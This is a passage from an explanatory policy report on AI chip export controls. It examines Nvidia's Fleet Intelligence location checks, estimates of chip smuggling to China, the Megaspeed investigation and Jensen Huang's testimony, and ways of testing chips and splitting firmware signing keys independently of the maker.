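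A feature can therefore be present in the product and do very little. It may work only on the newest chips, the maker may leave it off by default, or the customer may be free to remove it. These limits multiply. Suppose 70% of exported chips can run a check, half of those go to customers who have to use it, and 90% of those customers leave it running. The check would then cover 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 31.5% of exports. Smugglers would focus on the other 68.5%, so the check would probably catch an even smaller share of *smuggled* chips.

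### Fleet Intelligence, from option to requirement

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a location check that a major chip maker has offered its customers. Reuters revealed it in December 2025, in an article that The Standard ran as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia had been demonstrating the tool privately for some months. An Nvidia official said it would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can. Customers would choose whether to install it.

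Nvidia then described the software in a blog post as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for keeping data centres running well. The post covered power use, overheating and failing parts, but didn't mention smuggling. Nvidia also wrote that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. China's internet regulator had questioned the company about backdoors less than five months earlier, so Nvidia had reason to present the tool this way even if it also hoped to satisfy Congress.

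Letting users refuse the software was an obvious weakness, because a smuggler has no reason to install a program that reports to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted at the time that the opt-in design might limit the software's usefulness against smuggling. Dorsey wrote in May 2026 that the missing piece was a standardised requirement to use the service.

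Nvidia made the software generally available that same month, for free. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects readings from the GPUs and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can see them on a dashboard. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent also obtains signed measurements from each GPU. An Nvidia service compares these with Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or a fail.

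Nvidia's release announcement explains how the tool checks that a GPU is genuine and unaltered, but it doesn't describe a timing check like the one the official outlined in December. The dashboard groups machines by the physical or cloud location in which the customer enrolled them. This helps with managing a fleet but isn't independent evidence of where the machines are.

Pressure on customers to take part grew in November 2026. Early that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia's statement describes the software as a way for customers to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where.

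That description makes the customer responsible for proving where its chips are. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg as calling the wider overhaul a departure from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, and Nvidia had indeed called the software optional only a year earlier. But the company gave no start date, and it didn't say which chips the requirement covers or what happens to a neocloud that refuses, as Voltgrid News points out.

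Some customers may welcome the requirement. In November BIS began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, said his company would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He also worried about another layer of compliance for honest buyers, but his willingness to adopt the tool suggests that buyers distrust tracking less when accepting it is a way to get chips at all.

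### What Fleet Intelligence can prove

On a chip that supports signing, Fleet Intelligence can prove that a genuine Nvidia GPU with a particular identity responded on a particular day, and that its firmware matched a version Nvidia had approved. With a daily record of this kind, an auditor would know which GPUs to ask about if 500 of a customer's 10,000 stopped responding in the same week.

The location evidence is weaker, at least as Nvidia has explained it. An IP address shows where traffic joins the internet, which may be far from the chip. A customer's label shows only where the customer said it put the machine. The evidence could be much stronger if Nvidia has added the timing check that its official described in 2025. But for outsiders to judge that check, the company would need to publish how it measures the delay and how many servers it uses.

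Another gap is that the software monitors Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, but offers signed checks only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. To check a Hopper chip, an auditor would have to trust ordinary readings from a computer that the customer controls. Nvidia told Reuters that Blackwell has more security features for attestation than earlier generations and that it was looking at options for the older chips. The doubts about the H100's protection against old firmware support that explanation. But the demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s used the chips' ability to sign a reply, so Nvidia could probably offer Hopper owners an imperfect check if it wanted to. Even an imperfect check would help, because a smuggler would have to spend time and money defeating it.

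Customers can also uninstall the agent, according to *RPM Installation* in Nvidia's documentation for the tool. A neocloud that has to use Fleet Intelligence would presumably break its terms with Nvidia by removing it, but somebody at Nvidia would have to notice and be willing to act against a paying customer. Nvidia has said that the agent only reads data and can't change how a GPU works, so a smuggled chip would keep running normally after the reports stopped. This choice is deliberate, and reasonable given the company's objections to kill switches, but it means the software has no effect on smuggling unless people follow up on what it detects.

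Nvidia has published the agent's code, which helps customers who fear spying by letting them see what leaves their machines. This helps a regulator less, because the agent mostly relays messages. The firmware that produces a signed answer runs inside the chip, and Nvidia owns the service that checks the answer.

Nvidia hasn't said what share of its data-centre GPUs the software covers, but it must be small. Even at $50,000 each, the 100,000 GPUs it reported would cost $5 billion, about four days of Nvidia's current data-centre revenue. The chips in the Megaspeed allegation were reportedly worth at least $7.5 billion. Coverage should rise once foreign neoclouds have to take part, but Nvidia's announcement doesn't extend the requirement to distributors, universities or ordinary companies abroad. A shell company that buys servers and never opens a data centre could avoid the requirement. Even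 a perfect location check wouldn't show who is using the chips over the internet.

### The limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has more experience with a restriction it wanted for its own reasons. In early 2021, people were buying its gaming cards in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid new coins to people whose computers did certain calculations, and gamers struggled to find a card at the normal price. Miners were also unreliable customers. After cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018, unsold cards piled up in the supply chain, and Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter to January 2019 was 45% lower than a year before.

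In February 2021 Nvidia announced that a new gaming card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half its normal speed. The card's driver, the software a computer uses to control it, would recognise the calculations typical of Ethereum mining and slow them down. On the same day Nvidia announced a separate line of processors for miners. These had no display outputs, so miners couldn't resell them to gamers and undercut Nvidia's new cards. The limiter therefore helped gamers and let Nvidia sell different products to each group. A company spokesman said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

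Less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia itself released a test driver for software developers that disabled the limiter in some set-ups, letting the card mine at full speed. Nvidia told The Verge that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but people had already downloaded copies and kept sharing them.

About two months later, Nvidia announced new versions of several gaming cards with a revised limiter, including an RTX 3060 that wouldn't work with the faulty driver. The revision didn't fix the cards Nvidia had already sold. Outsiders kept working on the new version too, and by August 2021 mining software could recover roughly 70% of a limited card's full speed. In early 2022, hackers who had stolen data from Nvidia demanded that it remove the limiter. That May, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored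 full speed on most of the affected cards.

The limiter lost its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum changed to a system that doesn't need mining. The following month, users reported that a new Nvidia driver no longer applied the limit. Sales of the special mining processors had already fallen from a peak of $266 million in the quarter ending in August 2021 to $24 million two quarters later.

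### Wanted and unwanted features

The limiter shows that Nvidia can add a restriction to a mass-market product and revise it within months when it has a commercial reason to. This is evidence against the claim that every chip security feature needs years of work, although recognising one type of calculation is easier than proving where a chip is. Such a feature can also fail easily. Nvidia wanted the limiter to work, controlled every part of it and had promised the public that nobody could remove it, but still released a driver that switched it off. A regulator who finds a serious fault in a mandated location check therefore shouldn't assume bad faith.

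A chip maker may have less reason to repair a mandated feature than one it chose to add. When Nvidia's mining limiter broke, the company lost the benefit of separating gamers from miners, so it had its own reason to fix it. If a mandated location check breaks, the maker may lose nothing and may even sell a few more chips, and the engineers who could repair it have profitable work to do elsewhere. The check could stay broken without any deliberate sabotage, because the company gives the repair low priority.

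The law can supply the missing incentive, and there is some evidence that this works. Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H20 in China without a licence only because it had restricted them, and no customers are publicly known to have unlocked the A800's faster interconnect or the H20's missing computing performance. If customers had done so, Nvidia could have lost a market worth billions of dollars. The comparison is imperfect because a permanent speed limit is easier to protect than a check that has to exchange messages with servers around the world. But it suggests that a maker will build a restriction that is hard to remove for a government when its sales depend on it.

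Makers may also come to want some of the same features as regulators. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have linked large numbers of gaming cards to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. If a maker could detect this, it could push those customers towards its more expensive data-centre chips. A regulator could reasonably start with features like this one, which benefit both the maker and the public, and expect to need more supervision for a location check that exposes the maker's own customers.

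No public evidence shows that a chip maker has sabotaged a mandated AI chip security feature. Nvidia's faulty 2021 driver is the closest case, but it involved a voluntary feature on a gaming card, and nothing suggests that Nvidia released it on purpose. The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because no location mandate has taken effect, so makers have had almost no opportunity to sabotage one. Companies in other industries have cheated on mandatory tests, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

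The documented weaknesses of Fleet Intelligence are all lawful. Nvidia made the tool optional for most of its first year, left signed checks off its older chips and allowed customers to remove it. Each choice has an innocent explanation: customers' privacy, weaker security in older hardware, and the expectation that people can uninstall software from their own computers. The choices are equally consistent with a company that wanted to offer tracking without upsetting its customers and one that wanted to look cooperative without giving up much.

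Repair times would be better evidence of a maker's good faith than design choices. Suppose a maker usually fixes serious firmware faults within 30 days but leaves a known fault in its location check for 300 days. Technical difficulty might explain one such delay but would be a poor explanation for five in a row. To compare repair times, a regulator would need to know when the maker learned of each fault, and that date is normally in the company's internal records.

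## Knowing little and reporting less

When a company learned something can also determine whether it broke the law by not reporting it. A duty to report what it knows gives a chip maker a reason to avoid learning things it would have to report.

Suppose a customer buys $1 billion of chips a year. If the maker carries out a surprise inspection and finds that the customer has been diverting chips, it has to stop selling to that customer. At Nvidia's gross margin, it loses about $748 million a year in gross profit. If the maker never inspects, it is fined only if the government discovers the diversion on its own and then proves that the maker knew. If the chance of discovery is 10% and the chance of then proving knowledge is 25% (both figures are invented), the maximum fine of $2 billion costs the maker $50 million on average. Not inspecting therefore saves it almost $700 million.

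When chips are scarce and the customer pays only 5% more than the next buyer would, the chip maker loses $50 million by dropping the customer and no longer gains by not investigating.

Inspections also have some value to the maker, because a clean result gives it a defence if the customer later turns out to be a smuggler. But that gives the maker the most reason to inspect customers who will probably pass.

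### What counts as knowledge

US export rules try to remove this advantage by defining knowledge broadly. Under BIS's regulations, knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. The agency can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning more. So if a sales manager tells a distributor never to mention the final buyer, the company could legally count as knowing about a diversion that nobody there had confirmed.

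BIS can impose a civil penalty on a chip maker that exports a chip without a required licence, even if the maker made an honest mistake. When the maker sells a chip lawfully and somebody else diverts it, the maker's liability depends much more on what it knew. The maker then breaks the law mainly by selling to, financing or servicing the customer while knowing about the violation.

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. It also lists red flags, and an exporter that sees one has to look into it before going ahead. In May 2025 BIS published more red flags for AI chips, including payment from a country with no apparent connection to the deal and a data centre that can't show it has enough power, cooling or space to run what it ordered.

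Without a warning sign, however, the same guidance generally lets an exporter accept what the customer says. A company may not shut out unfavourable information, but it usually doesn't have to search for it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court applied a similar standard for wilful blindness in federal law. A defendant has to believe that a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so carelessness isn't enough.

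Failed location checks would probably count as warning signs and so add to a maker's legal exposure. A reluctant maker would therefore prefer a check that produces few warnings.

### How a report gets smaller

The simplest way for a chip maker to reduce what it has to report, without writing anything false, is to check little. It can check only whether a customer's name is on the government's lists of banned buyers, without asking who owns the customer or what its subsidiaries do. Public documents can reveal much more. For example, *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) used corporate records to trace links between Megaspeed and past Chinese state investment.

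Chip makers also learn less about who ends up with their chips when they sell through intermediaries. A maker can truthfully record an American or Taiwanese server builder as its customer without knowing who will use the chips. This can happen without either company intending it, but it is more suspicious if a maker moves a doubtful customer from direct sales to a distributor.

Much of the remaining information comes from paper declarations, in which a buyer names the end user and promises not to re-export. Declarations are easy to collect, and prosecutors can charge a buyer who lies on one, but a smuggler will sign one as readily as an honest buyer. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines.

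Broad categories can hide a pattern even when every figure is correct. In its annual report for the fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue to Singapore because it sorted sales by billing address, but products shipped there brought in less than 2%. Nvidia explained the difference in the report, and central billing offices are common, but a regulator looking for diversion would need the delivery addresses.

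A company can also report late. By the time it has finished an internal review, the chips may have moved again. To discourage this, BIS has since 2023 treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant possible violation as a reason for a harsher penalty, and it has offered companies credit for information about other companies' violations. Neither policy does much about a company that never looked for violations, unless an employee who noticed something comes forward.

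### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, partly for these reasons. The most widely cited estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In June 2025, it estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because its researchers had to extrapolate from reported cases and other indirect evidence.

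The Financial Times used a narrower method. In July 2025 it reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the United States stopped H20 sales. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. The total is a minimum because it leaves out any deal the reporters didn't find. At that rate, a year's smuggling would be worth at least $4 billion, not far below the $5 billion to $7 billion that the median estimate for 2024 implies.

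Courts have established far less smuggling than has been estimated. In the clearest case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their destination. That amount is about 2% to 3% of the estimated value of smuggling in 2024 alone.

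A separate indictment accused two Americans and two Chinese nationals of exporting about 400 A100s and receiving $3.89 million from China, as The National (2025) reported. Prosecutors said the defendants used a Florida company with "Realtor" in its name that never dealt in property.

The largest case before Megaspeed involves Super Micro, which builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the company, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. The prosecutors alleged that the scheme involved about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in South-East Asia, and that the defendants set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren then urged the Commerce Department to act. They wrote that Jensen Huang's denials of diversion "were contradicted by reporting available", according to 3DTested's *US senators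 want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*.

| Case | Amount | What had been established |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Guilty pleas |
| Florida indictment | About 400 A100s | Allegations in the 2025 indictment |
| Singapore fraud case | About $390 million of servers | Allegations in the 2025 charges |
| Super Micro case | About $2.5 billion of servers, of which prosecutors say only part is known to have gone to China | Allegations in the 2026 charges |
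| Megaspeed | Several figures, from $4.6 billion to $13.3 billion | Criminal investigation; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |

Smugglers have good reason to hide, so the small proven total doesn't show that the estimates are too high. But the estimates depend heavily on what happened at a few large customers, especially Megaspeed.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which rents out computing power in South-East Asia, reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2023, including more than 136,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). That number of GPUs is close to the median estimate for all chips smuggled to China in 2024. An estimate of total smuggling could change by tens of thousands of chips depending on whether Megaspeed's chips stayed in its data centres.

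Reuters later obtained internal records that show a larger sum, $13.3 billion, in Megaspeed contracts for Nvidia hardware that the United States restricts for China, including deals with a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba (AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The records cover 110 contracts that Megaspeed approved in 2024 and 2025 (The News International, *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur*, 2026).

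The contract total isn't an estimate of smuggling, because the same server could appear in two contracts, one when Megaspeed bought it and one when Megaspeed leased it out. Chinese companies could also often rent restricted chips legally if the chips stayed outside China. The records don't show that the hardware reached China, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026). The Information's $7.5 billion figure does refer to chips that allegedly reached Chinese firms.

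The US Justice Department is leading the criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Investigators sent Nvidia a subpoena around the end of November, but the company isn't the focus of the investigation. Kagi News reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said prosecutors had found no evidence that Nvidia or Huang committed a crime. His statement matters a great deal for criminal liability, which requires a wilful violation, but it doesn't settle whether Nvidia checked Megaspeed well enough or whether BIS could bring a civil case.

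### From "no evidence" to smuggling

Huang made his best-known denial in May 2025, when he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The Chip Security Act had been introduced days earlier, and The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* presented the bill as a demand that Nvidia prove his claim. Part of Huang's argument was that Nvidia's largest systems weighed nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack. That was true of those systems, but not of a single eight-chip server or the individual chips that smugglers had been selling.

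Some evidence was already public. The New York Times had reported on the smuggling trade in 2024, and Singapore had brought its fraud charges three months before Huang spoke. Huang himself has since said that he learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). An investigation doesn't prove diversion, and Huang could honestly have thought that Megaspeed would be cleared. But saying "we have found no diversion" would have been much easier to defend than saying there was "no evidence of any".

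| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Huang learns that the US government is investigating Megaspeed, by his account |
| Later, before the block | Nvidia learns that Megaspeed doesn't want it to look into some chips at its data centres |
| May 2025 | Huang says there is no evidence of diversion; US investigators ask Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list |
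| 1 December 2026 | Huang tells House investigators under oath that he doesn't deny smuggling |
| 3 December 2026 | Huang tells the Senate Banking Committee that he believes smuggling is happening |

Two House committees questioned Huang for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. Representative Brian Mast, chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, reminded him that he had called reports of diversion "fake news and Huawei propaganda". Huang answered, "I see reports of it. And I'm not denying it," as quoted in IANS's *Republican House chairmen release Nvidia chief Huang's interview transcript* (2026). But he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

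At the Senate hearing two days later, Huang went further on smuggling, telling senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". But he softened his defense of Megaspeed, and his written statement now said only that he "did not believe" it was diverting chips. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that the earlier sentence was about what Megaspeed did, while the new one was about what Huang believed at the time, so later proof of diversion wouldn't contradict it.

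Huang also told senators he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. The legal standard is lower than belief. A company can think a customer is probably honest and still be aware of facts it has a duty to check.

Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). That is about one such answer for each of the transcript's 253 pages. According to the committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not say how many chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia had made or why Nvidia stopped selling to it. He repeatedly said that Tim Teter, the general counsel, was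 responsible for export compliance.

The two Republican chairmen accused Huang of "willful blindness" to his role in national security. Their accusation isn't a legal finding, and they chose which excerpts to highlight. Many of the questions concerned his private life or his security clearance, so the number of non-answers doesn't measure what he knew about diversion. The chief executive of a company this size also can't know every customer's order history. But Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars of hardware and Nvidia had cut it off during a federal investigation, so one would expect Huang to remember why.

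Teter's testimony makes the gap harder to explain. Huang had said that he learned of the 2025 block "quite a bit later". The next day Teter testified that he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted the decision, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). One of them must be mistaken, but it may not matter much which one for Nvidia's own liability. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, and Teter, as general counsel, knew about the block.

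The committee's summary also lists testimony that Huang routinely deletes his messages. People delete messages for many ordinary reasons, and nothing published shows that he did it to hide diversion. But a rule that depends on what executives knew is hard to enforce if their messages no longer exist.

### Nvidia's explanation

Huang defended Nvidia by telling the House committees that its investigations and site visits had found no evidence to support the allegations about Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). A company that sends people to a customer's data centres isn't simply avoiding the facts.

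If Megaspeed kept inspectors away from some of its chips, a clean result from the visits covers only the rest. Inspectors who count machines without checking their identities could also miss a substitution like the one alleged in the Super Micro case. At the hearing transcribed in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), Warren accused Huang of lying when he said that Nvidia had counted every Megaspeed chip. She said some had reportedly turned up in a data-centre project in Shanghai, but that remains an allegation.

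A customer's objection to an inspection is a warning sign, so Nvidia should be judged mainly on how long it kept selling to Megaspeed after Megaspeed objected. The public timeline places the objection somewhere between 2024 and June 2025, so the sales could have continued for a few weeks or for more than a year. A few weeks would mean Nvidia reacted quickly, while a year would look much worse, even if Nvidia thought the allegations were false.

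Investigators already suspected Megaspeed and had asked for the sales records, and Nvidia didn't conceal the company from them. Congress and investors knew less. In December 2026, some 18 months after the block, Huang said publicly for the first time that Nvidia had had concerns about Megaspeed. During those months, Congress debated whether chip makers needed a duty to report diversion at all.

### The mining-sales settlement

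Regulators have penalised Nvidia once before for telling the public less than its own staff had reported. In 2017 cryptocurrency miners were buying large numbers of its gaming cards. Sales staff, particularly in China, told the company they believed mining was significantly increasing demand. In its quarterly filings, Nvidia reported strong growth in gaming revenue but didn't tell investors how much of it depended on miners.

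In May 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Nvidia had made inadequate disclosures in two consecutive quarters. Nvidia had told investors that cryptocurrency mining affected another part of its business, and the SEC said this gave the impression that mining didn't significantly affect its gaming business. Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

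The case is a documented example of a broad category hiding a fact that mattered, although it concerned investors rather than export controls and involved no smuggler or banned customer. Nvidia had sold gaming cards, so "gaming revenue" was accurate but incomplete. Nvidia could also fairly say that it couldn't measure mining precisely, because shops don't ask customers what they plan to do with a card. But its staff had seen enough for the SEC to conclude that Nvidia should have told investors about the mining.

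The penalty was about 0.2% of Nvidia's gaming revenue in the two quarters. A fine that small gives a company little reason to collect better information and might even encourage sales staff to put less in writing.

### TSMC and the chips that reached Huawei

TSMC had a similar problem as a foundry. It stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US rules. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip and found silicon that TSMC had made. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, whose order matched the Huawei part. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

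Citing government officials, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these pieces of silicon. Reuters reported the following month that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

TSMC said it had followed the law. It has also told investors that a foundry's place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about who finally uses a chip. That argument is serious, since a foundry never meets the end user. But TSMC had the design files and had made an earlier Ascend chip for Huawei itself. It also should have questioned a small designer's order for a very large number of powerful AI chips. No public evidence shows that TSMC knew it was working for Huawei.

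BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that made ignorance expensive. It told foundries to *presume* that a chip made with an advanced process was a restricted AI chip, and therefore needed a licence for many destinations. A foundry could overcome the presumption in three main ways:

- BIS had approved the chip's designer, or the designer met conditions for temporary authorisation.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself outside China and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
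- A packaging company that BIS had approved confirmed the transistor count.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a powerful AI chip can't easily pass as something else. The foundry can also check the transistor count on the chip itself, without trusting the customer's description of what the chip is for. For designers that have authorisation but not full approval, the foundry has to collect a detailed vetting form and report to BIS every quarter.

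Under the ordinary knowledge standard, a foundry that asked no questions could often go ahead with the sale. Under the presumption, it needs evidence before it can ship, so it has to learn about the customer to make the sale. But the rule burdens honest small designers, who have to fill in forms that Nvidia and other approved companies avoid. It also covers only manufacturing and packaging, not the resale of finished chips.

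### How far a maker can see

Chip makers say they can't control what happens to a chip after it has been sold several times. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate that the supply chain is vast and complicated and that chips leak out of it. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026) also reports that he denied Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything.

This is mostly right for small shipments. The 400 A100s in the Florida indictment would fit in 50 servers. A reseller could gather that many from several suppliers, and Nvidia would have little chance of noticing unless somebody later asked it to repair them. A rule that held the maker responsible for every such case would punish it for crimes it couldn't reasonably prevent, and might lead it to stop selling to small foreign buyers.

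The argument is much weaker for a customer like Megaspeed. Nvidia had approved it as a preferred cloud partner, visited its sites and was able to put it on a no-sell list. Its purchases were also large enough to stand out. At roughly 1.3 kilowatts each, including a share of the server's other parts, 136,000 GPUs need nearly 180 megawatts before cooling. Nvidia could have compared that with the power available at Megaspeed's data centres, the kind of check BIS's 2025 guidance describes.

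A chip maker can only do so much, even with a large customer. Huang said Nvidia was learning from media reports about "affiliates" that Megaspeed may have worked with, according to NPR. A supplier has no power to search another company's files, and a determined customer can create new affiliates faster than anyone can investigate them. But the supplier can ask for a list of affiliates before it ships the next order, and refuse to ship if the customer won't provide one.

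## Checking compliance without relying on the maker

A customer's list of affiliates and a chip maker's reports to the government are only useful if somebody else can check them. A good rule is that no company should supply the only evidence of its own compliance. The Commerce Department would break that rule if it accepted Fleet Intelligence as proof of compliance, because Nvidia controls the firmware, the keys and the service that determines whether a chip passes. Nvidia may run all of this honestly, but outsiders would have no independent way to confirm it.

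### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

A government test doesn't help much if the product behaves differently during the test. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that kept nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions within the legal limit of 0.07 grams a mile only in the laboratory. In the official test, the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. Manufacturers ran most of these tests themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated some.

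Software can easily distinguish driving on rollers from driving on a road, because on rollers the wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves, and the speed follows a known curve for a known time. According to the EPA, Volkswagen's software used the steering position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running to recognise the test, and then turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it switched to another setting, under which the cars emitted 10 to 40 times as much NOx as the rules allowed.

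Outsiders discovered the problem by measuring cars' emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, gave a team at West Virginia University about $50,000 to test three diesel cars in California in 2013 with portable exhaust analysers. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW X5 generally stayed within the limit, which suggested that the equipment worked and that a diesel car could comply. Both Volkswagens passed when the researchers tested them on rollers in a state laboratory.

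The team published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled cars for a software update. California tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen later admitted that its staff had used software updates to make some cars better at recognising a test. Regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels until it explained the difference between test and road emissions, and it confessed to them in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

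An AI chip could detect a test too. Its firmware can record how long the chip has been running and how many other chips it is connected to, and software on the server can identify the address that sent a location challenge. A laboratory that runs two new chips on a bench for a week, using challenges from a published address, would repeat the EPA's mistake. Nobody has accused a chip maker of cheating this way, but designing the tests to prevent it takes little effort.

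### Testing chips the way buyers use them

Independent testing should start before a chip goes on sale. The maker would give a laboratory the firmware's source code, and the laboratory would compile it and confirm that the result exactly matches what the maker intends to ship. Its engineers would then try to defeat the location check, for example by replaying old answers, loading older firmware or extracting a secret key. They would also measure how quickly the chip can sign a reply, so that the distance calculation doesn't rely on the maker's figure.

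Testing before sale can't show what the maker ships afterwards. The regulator should also buy chips anonymously from ordinary resellers and run them in commercial data centres for months. If a chip's firmware differs from the version the laboratory approved, the maker has to explain why. Nevada's gambling regulator does something similar with slot machines. Manufacturers submit their software for approval, and inspectors later check machines on casino floors for unapproved versions.

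Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a stricter system for security processors that would enforce international agreements on AI. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, with chips randomly assigned to testing facilities. About one in a thousand finished devices would undergo much more thorough testing, including detailed imaging of the silicon. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would be selected for the thorough tests.

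That sampling rate matters for faults in particular chips, such as a batch whose keys somebody has copied. A weak location check in the firmware would be in every chip of that model, so a tester needs only one chip to find it. The hard part is knowing what to look for, and having more testers helps. Aarne and Petrie also want security researchers to be able to obtain randomly selected devices to attack.

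Publishing the design lets still more people inspect it. Aarne and Petrie argue that a patient, open process would probably produce more secure chips, because commercial developers rush to beat competitors and buyers struggle to judge security. One of their examples is Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks its firmware and proves its identity. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, so at least some of this work is compatible with the companies' commercial interests.

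Publishing a design doesn't show that the chips on sale follow it, so the laboratory still needs to buy chips. People can also hide a weakness in a published design. In 2006 the US government published Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method for generating random numbers. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out a possible back door the following year, but the government didn't withdraw the method until 2014.

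Rewards for finding flaws give outsiders a reason to do this work. Apple offers up to $2 million for reports of the most serious attacks on its devices. A smuggler moving $100 million of chips might pay more than that for a reliable way to fake a location. The reward doesn't have to match every such offer, because the smuggler's method loses its value as soon as one honest researcher finds the same flaw and the maker repairs it.

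Researchers should send each report to the regulator and the maker at the same time. If only the maker receives it, the maker can delay acting on the flaw or refuse to pay the researcher unless they stay silent. The regulator's copy would also show when the maker learned of the flaw, so the regulator could compare repair times.

### Splitting control of the keys

A chip accepts new firmware only if it is signed with the right secret key. If the maker alone holds this key, it can replace a sound location check with a weak one on every chip that installs the update. Existing cryptographic methods can split the key into three shares so that any two holders can sign together but none can sign alone. The holders might be the maker, the testing laboratory and a body that foreign customers trust.

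Splitting the key also protects against theft, because one successful hack at the maker would no longer be enough to forge an update. If each holder has a 1% chance per year of having its share stolen, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two shares in a year is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key.

The main drawback is slower repairs. The maker shouldn't have to wait for others to approve a fix for a dangerous bug. One solution would be to let the maker sign an emergency fix alone, but have the fix expire after 30 days unless another holder approves it. After the fix expires, the chip would have to keep running and only fail its location checks, because shutting it down would turn the arrangement into a kill switch.

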